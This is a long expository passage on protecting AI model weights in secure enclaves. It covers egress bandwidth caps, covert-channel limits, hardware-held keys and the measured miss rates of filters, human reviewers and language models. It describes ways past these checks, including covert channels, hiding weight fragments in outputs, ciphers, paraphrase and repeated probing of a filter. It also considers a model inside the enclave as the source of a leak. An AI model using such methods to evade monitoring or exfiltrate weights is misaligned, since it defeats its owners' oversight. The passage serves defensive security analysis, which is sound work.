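In Zhang's own evaluation, the system passed all 33 test tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases each. Even if those cases were a random sample, zero failures in 119 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, and Zhang warns against reading the results as general rates. The tests measured whether the software enforced its rules, not how often people would approve a harmful message. The system also cannot stop a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

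### Which enclave data could carry a label from birth

In a weight enclave, labels would work best for data whose origin settles the question.

| Data | Label at creation | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Highest level, never releasable | The training program labels every copy it saves |
| Public test questions brought in from outside | Unclassified, signed before entry | The file has not changed since |
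| Table of test scores | Releasable, signed by the scoring program | Reviewers have approved that program and its format |
| Machine temperatures and request counts | Releasable, signed by the monitoring program | The program never reads weights or text |
| Researcher's written report | None that a program can justify | A person has to read it |
| Transcripts and error logs with free text | None that a program can justify | They may contain anything the system handled |
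| Model's answers to customers | Only a general label for all answers | The label cannot depend on what each answer reveals |

A score file shows what labelling at birth would involve. The company's reviewers read the source code of the scoring program, confirm that it writes only test names and numbers in a fixed layout, and sign the finished program. Before the enclave starts the program, a security chip or other trusted component checks that nobody has altered it. The program gets access to a labelling key only if it passes this check. It signs each score file as releasable, and the guard checks the signature and the layout, so nobody has to read the scores one by one.

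This resembles Gjertsen's automatic marking, except that his program handles data of only one level, so its output can safely take that level. A scoring program works on answers derived from the weights, so under the inheritance rule its scores would be as secret as the weights. The "releasable" label is therefore an exception that the reviewers grant in advance because the format can carry so little. If they later allow a free-text comment field, that reason no longer holds, and the company should revoke the key until they have reviewed the program again.

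Weights get the most reliable label, since no one needs to judge whether they are secret, but keeping the label attached is difficult. Compressing the file or copying half of it creates a new item, which is unlabelled unless the enclave's software passes the label on. A guard that stops unlabelled data will still hold the new item back, so a thief would do better to get the weights into something that a trusted program will sign.

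A program could sign every answer the model generates as "model output, releasable to customers", and the signature would prove that the answer came from the approved model and that nobody had altered it on the way. But an answer containing a fragment of the weights would receive the same label as any other answer, so the guard could not use the label to tell them apart.

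## The view that volume should be capped because content cannot be judged

If a program inside the enclave hides part of the weights in an answer, a label will not reveal it, and a word list or a careful reader probably won't either. Supporters of an egress cap plan for this case and assume that whoever composes the outgoing data may be working for a thief.

Their argument extends the earlier example of a report whose wording hides fifty bits. If a guard would accept any of *M* versions of a file, the sender's choice among them can convey log₂ *M* bits. Stricter rules make *M* smaller but cannot reduce it to one, because a file with only one acceptable version would give its recipient no new information. A machine can count the bits on a link without understanding them, and that count limits what any sender can convey. The timing of messages can convey a little more, but sending them at fixed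 intervals would prevent this.

### The confinement problem

The idea of accepting a limit on how much can leak goes back to the computer scientist Butler Lampson. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), he asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program did not pass the data to its owner. A customer can complain about wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

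Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. He found that a program could leak data through storage that others read later, its legitimate outputs, and covert channels such as its effect on how busy the machine is. He doubted that anyone could rigorously list every such path in even a moderately complex system.

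Lampson's example of a legitimate output was the bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy, and the amount charged can carry information. He estimated that a restricted form of bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. That seems right, since a bill for any sum below $1,000, to the cent, has 100,000 possible values and can carry nearly 17 bits.

To reduce the leak to zero, he proposed letting the customer determine the bill, much as a buyer states the price on a purchase order and the seller may refuse it. This takes the choice away from the untrusted program. An enclave's owner could do something similar where a trusted machine can recompute an output, but nobody can work out a single correct answer to a customer's open question.

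Covert channels were harder. The operating system would have to force the program's side effects to match what the customer had specified, perhaps by slowing the program down, and this could take substantial computing resources. Lampson mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage: bounding the capacity of the covert channels. An egress cap applies the same trade-off to everything that leaves, including legitimate outputs.

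### The 1985 limits and their weak basis

Twelve years later, the US government put numbers on the bargain. In its criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems, the Department of Defense (1985) gave developers three rates for covert channels:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel was "high", and a system that had one should not count as secure.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel was acceptable in most settings.
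- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible.

The highest figure was chosen because many computer terminals ran at about 100 bits per second, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print. The figure of 1 bit per second was a compromise, since slowing a covert channel often slows the system for honest users too. Neither reason has to do with the value of the secrets. A channel running at the "acceptable" rate of 1 bit per second carries about 3.9 million bytes in a year, or some 2,000 pages of plain text.

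Gligor (1993) made a similar criticism in the government's own guide, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. He wrote that no specific policy justified the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and that an owner could set them only after analysing the threat to a particular system.

In one example, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. One image takes about three and a half minutes to leak, so an hour's use leaks less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor called this threat negligible and thought that auditors would very probably notice use that long. But the whole collection would leak in about 24 days of continuous use, so his conclusion depends on somebody reading the audit records before then. He also noted that the criteria required only the ability to audit, and that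 auditors cannot learn what leaked if the thief encrypted it first.

In the other case, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, at the edge of what the criteria ignored, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes almost nine hours to leak and has expired by the time it has fully leaked. The tolerable rate for the images was therefore five million times that for the keys.

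Even such a limit can mislead if it describes only the long-run rate. Channel capacity, the usual measure, is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably over a very long time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, described a channel whose first bit takes one clock tick to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as *n* grows, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers any four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that carried 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity.

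Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" for use alongside capacity. The owner states how long a message must be, how quickly it must arrive and how accurately it must come through before the leak matters. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, a later review of covert channels, makes a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise and systems that fail only if a channel sustains a high enough rate. A key generator is the first kind of system, and a store of satellite images is closer to the second.

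An enclave would need to limit bursts as well as average volume. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day with no burst limit, the whole day's allowance could leave in the first minute. That hardly matters for a weight file that would take a thousand days to leave under the cap, but a key could leave at once.

### A hardware cap around the weights

The SL5 draft builds its network design around a volume cap. Thiergart and colleagues put the weight enclaves inside a larger secure network that has no connection to the outside world. Systems inside an enclave train, fine-tune and run a model or study its inner workings. They run only tested and signed code, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Researchers, weaker models and most experiments stay in the larger network.

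The cap appears in the draft's version of SC-7(10), NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. NIST's discussion of that control suggests techniques such as enforcing message formats, looking for unusual traffic and searching for hidden data. Most of them work only if somebody or something recognises the theft. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit, enforced by hardware, on how fast data can leave the enclave. They want the limit to "prevent weight exfiltration, even if attempts go undetected". Because the device only has to count the data passing through, it can be far simpler than a filter that parses documents, and easier for an evaluator to check. An intruder who takes over the enclave's software still cannot speed up the link.

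The draft states the assumption behind this plainly: the weights must be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the owner needs other controls. The draft therefore also suggests ways to keep the outputs small:

- Put any system that needs large volumes of data inside the enclave, so that its traffic never crosses the boundary.
- Strip out "thinking tokens", the working text that some models write before their answers.
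- Send out totals and averages, or only the part of a result that somebody needs.
- Send out a short plan for an experiment, and have a less capable model in the larger network carry it out.

The last of these could greatly reduce the volume released, because a one-page plan might replace thousands of lines of code. Reviewers would also have much less to read. But a plan is free text, so format rules would give little protection.

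Monitoring is the second layer. Thiergart and colleagues ask owners to track bandwidth use, watch for unusual traffic and hidden data, and respond to alarms. The cap makes this easier because it forces a thief to spread the transfer over months, which gives the monitors more time to notice. The cap still limits the loss if they miss everything.

A company that trains one model across several sites has to exchange large updates between them constantly, and the cap would force those updates onto encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. They speculate about a form of training in which couriers carry the updates once a day. They do not specify the size of the cap, which would depend on the model and the threat.

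### What size of cap would work

Under a cap of *C* bits per second, stealing a secret of *S* bits takes at least *S*/*C* seconds. This minimum is far longer for a terabyte of weights, which is 8 trillion bits, than for a strong modern encryption key, which is 256 bits.

| Cap (bits per second) | Most that can leave in a day | Time for a terabyte of weights | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
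| 1 | 10.8 kilobytes, about five pages of text | 254,000 years | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10.8 megabytes | 254 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 million | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 billion | 10.8 terabytes | 2.2 hours | Less than a millionth of a second |

An owner would set the cap by how many years the weights need protection. The owner should also allow for a thief who would settle for a smaller copy, since engineers can often store each weight with fewer digits and lose little of the model's ability. If the model will be out of date in three years and a quarter of a terabyte would be enough for a thief, the cap has to be about 21,000 bits per second, or 228 megabytes a day. That is more than 100,000 pages of plain text, which should be plenty for a group of researchers who export scores, summaries and plans.

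The cap would be too low for a company that serves the public from the same enclave. If customers received ten million one-page answers a day, the company would send out about 20 gigabytes a day, nearly 90 times the cap. A link with that capacity could carry a quarter of a terabyte in under two weeks. A thief could not use all of it, because customers would notice if their answers turned to nonsense, but the company would be relying on an estimate of how much a thief could use instead of on the cap itself. Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they are writing for laboratories whose models are valuable more for research inside the company than for answering customers. Data released under their cap also goes only to another closed network, so a thief would still have to get it out of there.

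The calculation has to cover every route out of the enclave. If two enclaves hold the same model and each has its own link, a thief can take the weights in half the time. Gligor advised evaluators to consider such combined channels, although the 1985 criteria did not require it. Physical media need separate treatment, since a single disk can hold more than the link would pass in years.

Normal traffic below the cap also makes theft harder. If the researchers use only a tenth of the 228 megabytes, a thief could finish in three years by using the whole allowance, but traffic would rise tenfold on the first day and the monitors should see it. Keeping to the usual volume would take him thirty years, and he would have to replace all the honest traffic with his own.

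### Small secrets pass under any cap

Strict formats also limit how much data a file can carry. In a file of 1,000 test scores, each between 0 and 0.9999 with four decimal places, every score has 10,000 possible values and so carries at most about 13.3 bits. The whole file carries at most about 13,300 bits. Sending out a terabyte of weights would take some 600 million such files, or about 16,500 years at 100 files a day. The capacity figures are upper limits, because they assume that the sender can set every digit freely and that nobody checks the scores.

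A 256-bit key would need only 20 of those scores. Rounding them to two decimal places halves the capacity of the file, but a key would still fit in 39 scores. The owner also could not lower the cap far enough to help. Even if the enclave changed its key every day, the cap would have to stay below 256 bits a day to keep each key safe until its replacement. That is 32 characters of plain text, too little for a usable connection.

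Some secrets are much smaller than a cryptographic key. If the underwater vehicle's operating depth could be any of 100 values, conveying it takes less than seven bits. A volume cap won't protect it, but an expert reviewer may still block a hull test report in which an honest engineer has revealed it.

Caps and inspection therefore protect against different losses. A cap protects very large secrets, such as model weights, even from a hostile sender, but a key or a page describing a new training method would fit under it. Inspection can catch a secret of any size, but it works best on honest mistakes and clumsy thefts, so it sets no firm limit on how much of the weights a patient thief could remove. A hostile sender who wants something small can get past both, so the owner has to keep small secrets out of that sender's reach.

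### Keys that software cannot read

That is possible for encryption keys. The SL5 draft's version of control SC-28(3) requires the enclave's AI accelerators, the chips that run the model, to hold their keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot read. A program can have the chip decrypt data without reading the key, so it cannot put the key in an outgoing file. Thiergart and colleagues also want data to arrive encrypted and be readable only inside the accelerator. The accelerator would then encrypt the data again before any other part of the computer could read it.

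This matters more because the draft sends large transfers on encrypted media. Anyone who secretly copied such a disk would need only its 256-bit key to read the terabyte of weights. Unless the key stays in hardware, it could leak in four minutes at the rate for which the table gives 254,000 years for the weights.

The protection depends on secure chips, and Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial accelerators fall short of their requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and manufacturers do not claim that their chips resist physical attack. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would release. Hardware features take years to develop, so the draft urges companies to approach chip makers early. It lists as an open question whether suitable chips will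 be ready in time.

Hardware can hide a key because machines can use it without anyone reading it. But engineers must know the vehicle's operating depth to design its hull, and any of them could then put it in a report. To protect such secrets, the owner still depends on how often filters and reviewers catch leaks.

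## How often filters and readers miss what they should stop

Every filter or reviewer has a false alarm rate, the share of permitted items it stops, as well as a miss rate. Lowering one is easy if the other can rise, since a guard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. An owner therefore needs both rates, measured on material like the traffic the guard will handle, and few published studies report them.

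Armed forces have reason to keep a guard's miss rate secret. *Genoa TIE, Advanced Boundary Controller Experiment* (Monteith, 2001) describes an early attempt at measurement. An automated guard controlled traffic between parts of Project Genoa, a Pentagon prototype meant to help national leaders prevent international crises. The experiment covered filters that check a message's form and filters that analyse its language. Most other public figures come from researchers who tested one or both kinds of filter on company e-mail or on leaked or declassified documents.

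### Word rules against software that learns

Mitsubishi Electric wanted to stop its staff from e-mailing confidential material by accident. *Keeping the Good Stuff In* (Yerazunis, Kato and colleagues, 2010) describes two attempts, both tested on about 14,000 Japanese e-mails that people had already sorted by hand. The first used 170 search patterns, a long dirty-word list that native speakers adjusted for accuracy. It let 11% of the confidential e-mails through.

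The researchers then tried filters that learn from sorted examples, as spam filters do. One counted short phrases that turned up more often in confidential messages. Another measured how well a message fitted statistical models of confidential and non-confidential messages, and a third used the boundary that separated the two groups by the widest margin. The researchers trained each filter on nine tenths of the e-mails and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times so that every e-mail was tested once. The results below come from one such run.

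| Filter | Confidential e-mails missed, of 12,555 | Harmless e-mails stopped, of 1,690 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 141 (1.1%) | 17 (1.0%) |
| Statistical model | 49 (0.4%) | 56 (3.3%) |
| Widest margin | 30 (0.2%) | 57 (3.4%) |
| Alarm if any of the three objects | 11 (0.1%) | 95 (5.6%) |

Over three runs with different random groupings, the combined filters caught 99.93% of the confidential e-mails and stopped 5.2% of the harmless ones. If the filters' mistakes had been unrelated, only about one confidential e-mail in ten million would have got past all three. In fact, eleven out of 12,555 did, because some messages were hard for every method.

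Yerazunis and colleagues tested no human readers, so their evidence does not support their conclusion that learned filters sort e-mail better than people do. They assumed that people would do about as well as the word patterns people had written, but a manager may recognise a confidential message without being able to say which words show this. People also supplied the labels used as the correct answers. The random grouping of e-mails probably helped the filters too, since a filter could be trained on an e-mail and tested on a reply that quotes it, or the reverse.

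A learned filter also cannot recognise a kind of secret it has no examples of. A new project has no past documents, and some projects' documents are too secret to hand over for training. Yerazunis and colleagues therefore restored a keyword list alongside the learned filters. The miss rate stayed below 0.1%, but the false alarm rate rose to 9.4%.

A security officer can read a list of 170 patterns, but a learned filter may weigh many thousands of words and provide no explanation for its decisions. *Advanced Classification Lists (Dirty Word Lists) for Automatic Security Classification* (Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues, 2015) describes software that learns from examples but must discard nearly all the words it considers, which leaves a list short enough for a person to inspect. An officer could then notice and remove a misleading entry, such as the name of an office that happened to write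 many secret reports. The discarded words presumably carried some useful information, so the shorter list is likely to make a few more errors.

### Markings that give the answer away

The e-mail results look far better than those from real government secrets. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested six learned filters on 16,000 US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. It counted a cable as sensitive if it was officially marked Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret.

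Many cables repeat their secrecy level in the text. A paragraph may begin with "(C)" for Confidential, or a sentence may state that the cable is Secret. A simple filter based on word counts scored 99% on the raw cables, mostly by learning to find these markings. After the researchers removed them, the same kind of filter scored 86%.

This casts doubt on older results. Zainab and colleagues list a much-cited study by Hart and colleagues, who reported missing fewer than 3% of secret documents, with fewer than 1% of alarms false. Hart and colleagues did not describe removing markings from the WikiLeaks documents, so it is unclear how much of that success came from the text itself rather than the markings.

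The 99% figure is still relevant to a guard, because honest staff usually leave markings in place and a guard should stop files that carry them. But a plain word search can do that. A learned filter is useful for files without markings, such as an e-mail into which someone has pasted one paragraph of a secret report, and the lower figure applies to those.

All six filters missed about 13% of the sensitive cables, although they ranged from simple word counts to BERT, a small language model that takes account of the words around each word. BERT wrongly stopped about 8% of harmless cables (calculated from the published results), compared with about 14% for the best-known word-count method. It processed only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each cable, and more than half of the sensitive cables were longer than that. The word-count filters had no such limit and missed the same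 share, so the limit cannot fully explain BERT's misses.

Such different programs probably failed equally often because of the cables or their labels. An official may have marked a cable Secret because of who said something, which the text might not show. Officials also make mistakes. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), a study of State Department cables from the 1970s, found that some of the filter's apparent misses and false alarms were cables that officials had misclassified. If officials had mislabelled 5% of a collection, a filter that judged every cable correctly would score only 95%.

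### One forbidden file in 10,000

Even accurate filters produce mostly false alarms when forbidden files are rare. Suppose staff submit 10,000 files, one of which holds a secret, to a guard whose filter catches 95% of forbidden files and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. The filter will probably catch the secret, but it will also stop about 500 harmless files, so only about one in 530 stopped files is forbidden.

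If *p* is the share of forbidden files, *d* the share of them that the filter catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the harmless files dominate the bottom of the fraction however good *d* is. The same filter gives very different results on different mixtures:

| Forbidden files among 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless files stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
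|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 on average | 0.05 on average | 500 | 0.2% |

Most published tests resemble the top of this table. Nearly nine tenths of the Mitsubishi e-mails were confidential, and 52% of the cables in the 2026 study were sensitive. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of private information left in research papers' source files, tested language models on 300 invented comments, 200 of them sensitive. Forbidden items are scarcer even in collections of leaked government documents. In the embassy cables that *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) draws on, Unclassified or Confidential documents often outnumber Secret ones by about ten to one. Forbidden items are probably much scarcer still in a release queue, because honest staff submit only what they believe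 may leave.

Researchers use balanced collections because a filter needs plenty of examples of both kinds, but the share of alarms that are real does not carry over to a guard. In the Mitsubishi test, 99.3% of alarms were correct. With the same miss and false alarm rates but only one forbidden file in 10,000, the filter would raise about 520 false alarms for each real one.

At five minutes a file, a reviewer would need about 42 hours to check 500 stopped files, and would find at most one secret. If she approved all of them unread, she would be right 99.8% of the time but would release every secret the filter had caught. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, or one harmless file in 10,000. An owner could reach that rate by making the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more secrets.

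Stopping 5% of the ship-position messages described earlier would be intolerable, but a filter for them can have a false alarm rate close to zero because every valid message has the same layout. For free text, the owner has to choose between a filter that sends the reviewer mostly harmless files and one that rarely flags anything.

### What rarity does to a reader

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

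The 30% figure does not apply directly to a specialist reading a report, because finding a wrench in a picture takes seconds and needs no expertise. It does show that the same reviewer's miss rate can change. If a specialist did miss 30% of the secrets among the stopped files, the filter and reviewer together would catch 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%, of all secrets, and the chance of releasing a secret would rise from 5% to 33%. A reviewer who can only release files that the filter has stopped cannot reduce the filter's misses. She can release the harmless files, but she will also release some secrets by mistake.

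If she reads every file, as supporters of expert review want, she can catch secrets that match no pattern, like the pressure in the hull test report. But she then reads 10,000 files to find one secret, and the search experiment suggests that her attention will suffer.

In 1998 the US Congress ordered a search for nuclear weapons information in records that agencies had released or were about to release. The Energy Department re-examined pages that other agencies had already declassified, and found such information on a few thousand of the many millions it surveyed. Trained staff had therefore let secrets through during their normal work, rather than in a test. Nuclear specialists found what others had passed, which also supports the view that a reviewer must know the subject.

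The re-examination does not give a miss rate, however, because that would require the number of secret pages the first reviewers correctly held back. If they had missed 5,000 pages and held back 100,000, their miss rate would be about 5%, but if they had held back a million, it would be about 0.5%. The second reviewers will also have missed some pages.

Reviewers also disagree about what is sensitive, so the miss rate depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) call the task "inherently subjective" and cite earlier work in which a learned filter's performance changed when its training documents came from a different reviewer or a different official's files. This is only indirect evidence of disagreement, since the documents may also have differed. A direct test would have several reviewers judge the same files independently. If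 two experts agreed on only nine files in ten, no filter could agree with both of them on more than that.

### Language models as release reviewers

A language model can read every file cheaply and without getting bored, but its accuracy is an open question. At the October 2025 prices in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, reading 10,000 files of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $12.50 with OpenAI's GPT-5, or 70 cents with a smaller open model.

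Larooij and Graus tested language models on a rule in US freedom of information law that lets agencies withhold "deliberative" passages, meaning opinions and recommendations that officials wrote before a decision. The test used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents, and expert annotators had marked 29% of them as deliberative. They compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computer.

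Gemini did best with a plain question, catching 81% of the deliberative sentences, but 45% of the sentences it flagged were harmless. Qwen caught only 46% with the same question. When the researchers made it reason in steps and showed it five examples it had got wrong, it caught 80%, and 46% of its flags were wrong. The small local model came close to the commercial one, but both missed about a fifth of the sentences an agency would want to withhold.

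These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 26% for Gemini. If its errors were independent from sentence to sentence, it would flag at least one sentence in about 95% of harmless ten-sentence files. In practice the errors would cluster, since some files are full of opinions, but the guard would still send a large share of its traffic to a person.

The researchers also had copies of the model check one another. In the most elaborate version, a second copy criticised the first one's verdict and a third decided any disagreement. With Qwen's best instructions, this cut the share of deliberative sentences caught from 80% to 46%. Where the third copy sided with the second, 476 correct flags were withdrawn and only 129 correct ones were added. The Mitsubishi filters improved when combined because any one of them could raise a flag and none could cancel it. A company that uses several models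 to check a release should follow the same rule and accept more false alarms.

The test was harder than a real review because the models saw each sentence alone, whereas a reviewer has the whole document. But it was also easier in one respect, since deliberative sentences are unusually easy to recognise by their wording. Among the deliberative sentences identified correctly in every version of the test, 85% contained a word such as "I" or "we" and 75% a verb such as "could" or "should". A technical statement such as "The hull plates held at 61 bar" contains neither.

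Dobrovolskyi (2026) reports much better results in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*. He trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 78,358 examples to sort documents into seven categories, including passwords, medical records, confidential material and safe documents. It classified 95.0% of 1,000 test documents correctly. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, given the same instructions but no extra training, scored between 75.4% and 79.9%.

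The high score is weak evidence that the model would catch real secrets. All 1,000 test documents were synthetic, as were more than half of the training examples. Only 100 of the test documents were in the confidential category, and even a perfect score on 100 documents would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%. The model scored 93.8% on a second test of 500 documents from public collections, but that set had no confidential category because, as Dobrovolskyi notes, classified material is by definition unpublished. He also cut every document off after 6,000 characters, about two pages, and a guard that did the same would release any later pages unchecked.

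His reason for preferring a local model is sound, because an owner who sends a file to an outside company to learn whether it is secret has already released it. The reviewing model has to run on the high side, so the owner can only use models that can be installed there. This hardly limits the owner of a weight enclave, since the strongest model available may be the one inside. But the owner would then rely on that model to inspect its own output, which is a poor arrangement if the model itself might be the source of the leak.

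Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Larooij and Graus cite a study by McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) in which a filter's predictions made human reviewers substantially faster and more accurate. That is some reason to have a model point out suspicious passages to a reader, but it does not show that the model could release files alone.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate evasion

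Nearly all these figures measure how well a checker catches people who are not trying to deceive it. The Mitsubishi group divides employees into those who never make mistakes, those who sometimes do, and those who break the rules on purpose, perhaps as paid spies, and it claims to help only the second group. An industrial spy could encrypt the text, hide it in other data or carry it out on a memory stick. Even ROT-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, would defeat the filter unless its training examples included text in that cipher. A photograph of the page would also defeat it.

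A filter's answers also help an attacker who can keep trying, as the ISSE Guard's companion tool would allow. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each new wording is an independent try, an insider who can test twenty wordings without consequences has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Yerazunis and colleagues suggest returning a stopped e-mail to its sender, who can cancel it or override the alarm. That would help a careless employee catch a mistake but would not stop a dishonest one. If the first alarm instead triggered an investigation, the insider's chance would stay close to 5%.

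Learned filters carry a risk that word lists only partly share. Someone who can run a filter without limit can put large amounts of text through it, record which texts it flags, and train a copy on the results. The copy then reveals which topics and phrases the owner most wants to hide. A leak of the training collection would be worse, because the collection gathers the owner's most sensitive documents in one place.

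Tests on rewritten text come closer to simulating evasion. *Data Loss Prevention Based on Text Classification in Controlled Environments*, one of the Norwegian studies, noted in 2016 that researchers had done little to measure how well filters detect secret documents that have been summarised or reworded. But someone writing an honest summary is not looking for words that the filter ignores. In the White House test, the strongest clues were words like "we" and "should". An author who knew that could avoid them by writing "Option two costs less" and letting the reader infer the recommendation.

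Owners should therefore give the measured rates considerable weight when planning for carelessness, but very little when planning for a spy.

### A test that would settle more of the argument

A useful test would plant secrets in a real release queue. Specialists would take ordinary files that staff had submitted and add facts that a classification guide protects, some stated outright and others, like the hull pressure, that only a knowledgeable reader could infer. A second group of specialists would confirm that each planted fact could be inferred from its file. The guard's output would go to a dummy network, so a miss would harm nobody.

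Reviewers should not know which files contain planted secrets, how many there are or in which weeks the test takes place. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. Each type of checker should get the same files: a word list, a learned filter, a language model, an expert reading everything, an expert reading only what a filter stopped, and an expert with a model's help. The researchers would report misses and false alarms as separate figures, each broken down by tables, messages and free text.

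The length of the test depends on how often secrets are planted. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, a checker has to catch all of about 300 planted secrets. At one secret in 10,000 files, that means three million files, or 100,000 hours of reading at two minutes each. At one in 100, it means 30,000 files and 1,000 hours, which ten reviewers could finish in two and a half weeks. But reviewers would probably catch a larger share of secrets planted that often than they do in normal work, where secrets are rarer. The researchers could run most of the test at the higher rate and a smaller part at a lower one, to see how quickly performance falls as secrets get rarer.

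Studies usually leave out an adversary who adapts. A test with one would give a team of attackers a copy of the filter, the classification guide and some of the reviewers' past decisions. The attackers would try to convey particular facts to a partner on the low side, and they would succeed if the partner could state those facts. This measure counts both hidden codes and clever paraphrases. The attackers should be able to learn from each failure, with a limit on failures that matches how the owner would respond to an alarm in practice.

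Attackers who agreed on a code with a partner in advance would almost certainly get a few dozen bits past any checker of free text. The researchers should therefore measure how much gets out each month as well as whether anything does. If a language model missed no more honest mistakes than the experts and blocked no more harmless files, the case for having an expert read everything would be much weaker. If the attackers could move megabytes a month past every checker, an owner of model weights could not rely on inspection, however well it caught mistakes.

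## When harmless releases add up to a secret

A checker that judged every file correctly could still let a secret out in pieces, because an adversary can keep all the released files and read them together. Every method described so far, except the egress cap, judges one item at a time.

The US Army faced this problem when a newspaper reporter used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to ask for the four resource ratings of each of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified, but the Army refused the request because the full set would show how ready it was to fight (Quist 1992, *Classification of Compilations of Information*).

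A district judge ordered the Army to release the ratings. He did not see how a rule against releasing the full set could work, since different people could each ask for one unit. The Army replied that it would notice such an attempt early and stop answering. In 1982 an appeals court sided with the Army, largely because it deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation. By then the Army had changed the regulation to classify even a single unit's ratings as Confidential.

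The Army had thus relied on two remedies. It kept track of what it had released and stopped before the pieces together revealed a secret, or it classified the pieces themselves. Designers of release guards have the same two options.

### What the US rules require

Classification by compilation is the rule that items that are harmless individually may be secret when put together. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526, sets out the current rule. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standard for classification and that no single item already reveals. To meet that standard, an authorised official must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify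 or describe the damage.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, in force in August 2026, requires each unclassified part of such a collection to be marked "(U)", even if every part has that mark and the whole document is Secret. The document must also give clear instructions about when its parts form a classified collection and when they don't.

This is a problem for a guard that reads labels. The Norwegian prototype described earlier removed the parts of a message whose labels were too high and passed the rest. A guard that did this to a Secret collection whose parts were all marked "(U)" would release everything. It would also have to read the overall marking, and even then it could not stop someone from copying the parts into separate files and sending them one by one. The instructions that explain the danger are written in prose for people, so a guard that reads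 only labels could not use them.

A reviewer who notices a dangerous combination has limited powers too. Only an official with "original classification authority" can decide that a new fact is secret. Under the order, an employee without that authority who produces information she thinks should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order also says officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, so a vague worry about what someone might piece together is not enough.

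The Pentagon tries to settle such questions in advance. Its classification manual, DoD (2025), requires officials to record which compilations are classified in the security classification guides that reviewers use, and to review each guide at least every five years. A guide could then allow the release of one unit's ratings but not those of thirty. The manual also bars the public release of even unclassified guides, because the facts in one may together point to something critical.

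The US Navy had moved in the same direction in 2008. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Navy issued a dozen instructions telling officials to consider compilation when they updated their guides, because of the large volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation called the practice disputed and open to misuse, since it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

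The Defense Security Service's check for dangerous combinations was much narrower, because it covered only the files on a single disk. If an engineer sent one file on Monday's disk and a related one on Friday's, both disks could pass. The company kept a record of each transfer, but the procedure did not require the user to consult earlier records before the next transfer.

### The case for classifying a piece instead

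Some specialists think the government should almost never classify a collection of unclassified items. Quist defends what he calls the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. The Department of Energy applies this principle to nuclear secrets. If a jigsaw shows a secret picture, at least one essential piece must be secret, so if unclassified pieces reveal the picture, somebody made a mistake when classifying them.

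The principle would make item-by-item checking sufficient, because a guard that reliably stopped the essential piece could release all the others in any order to anyone.

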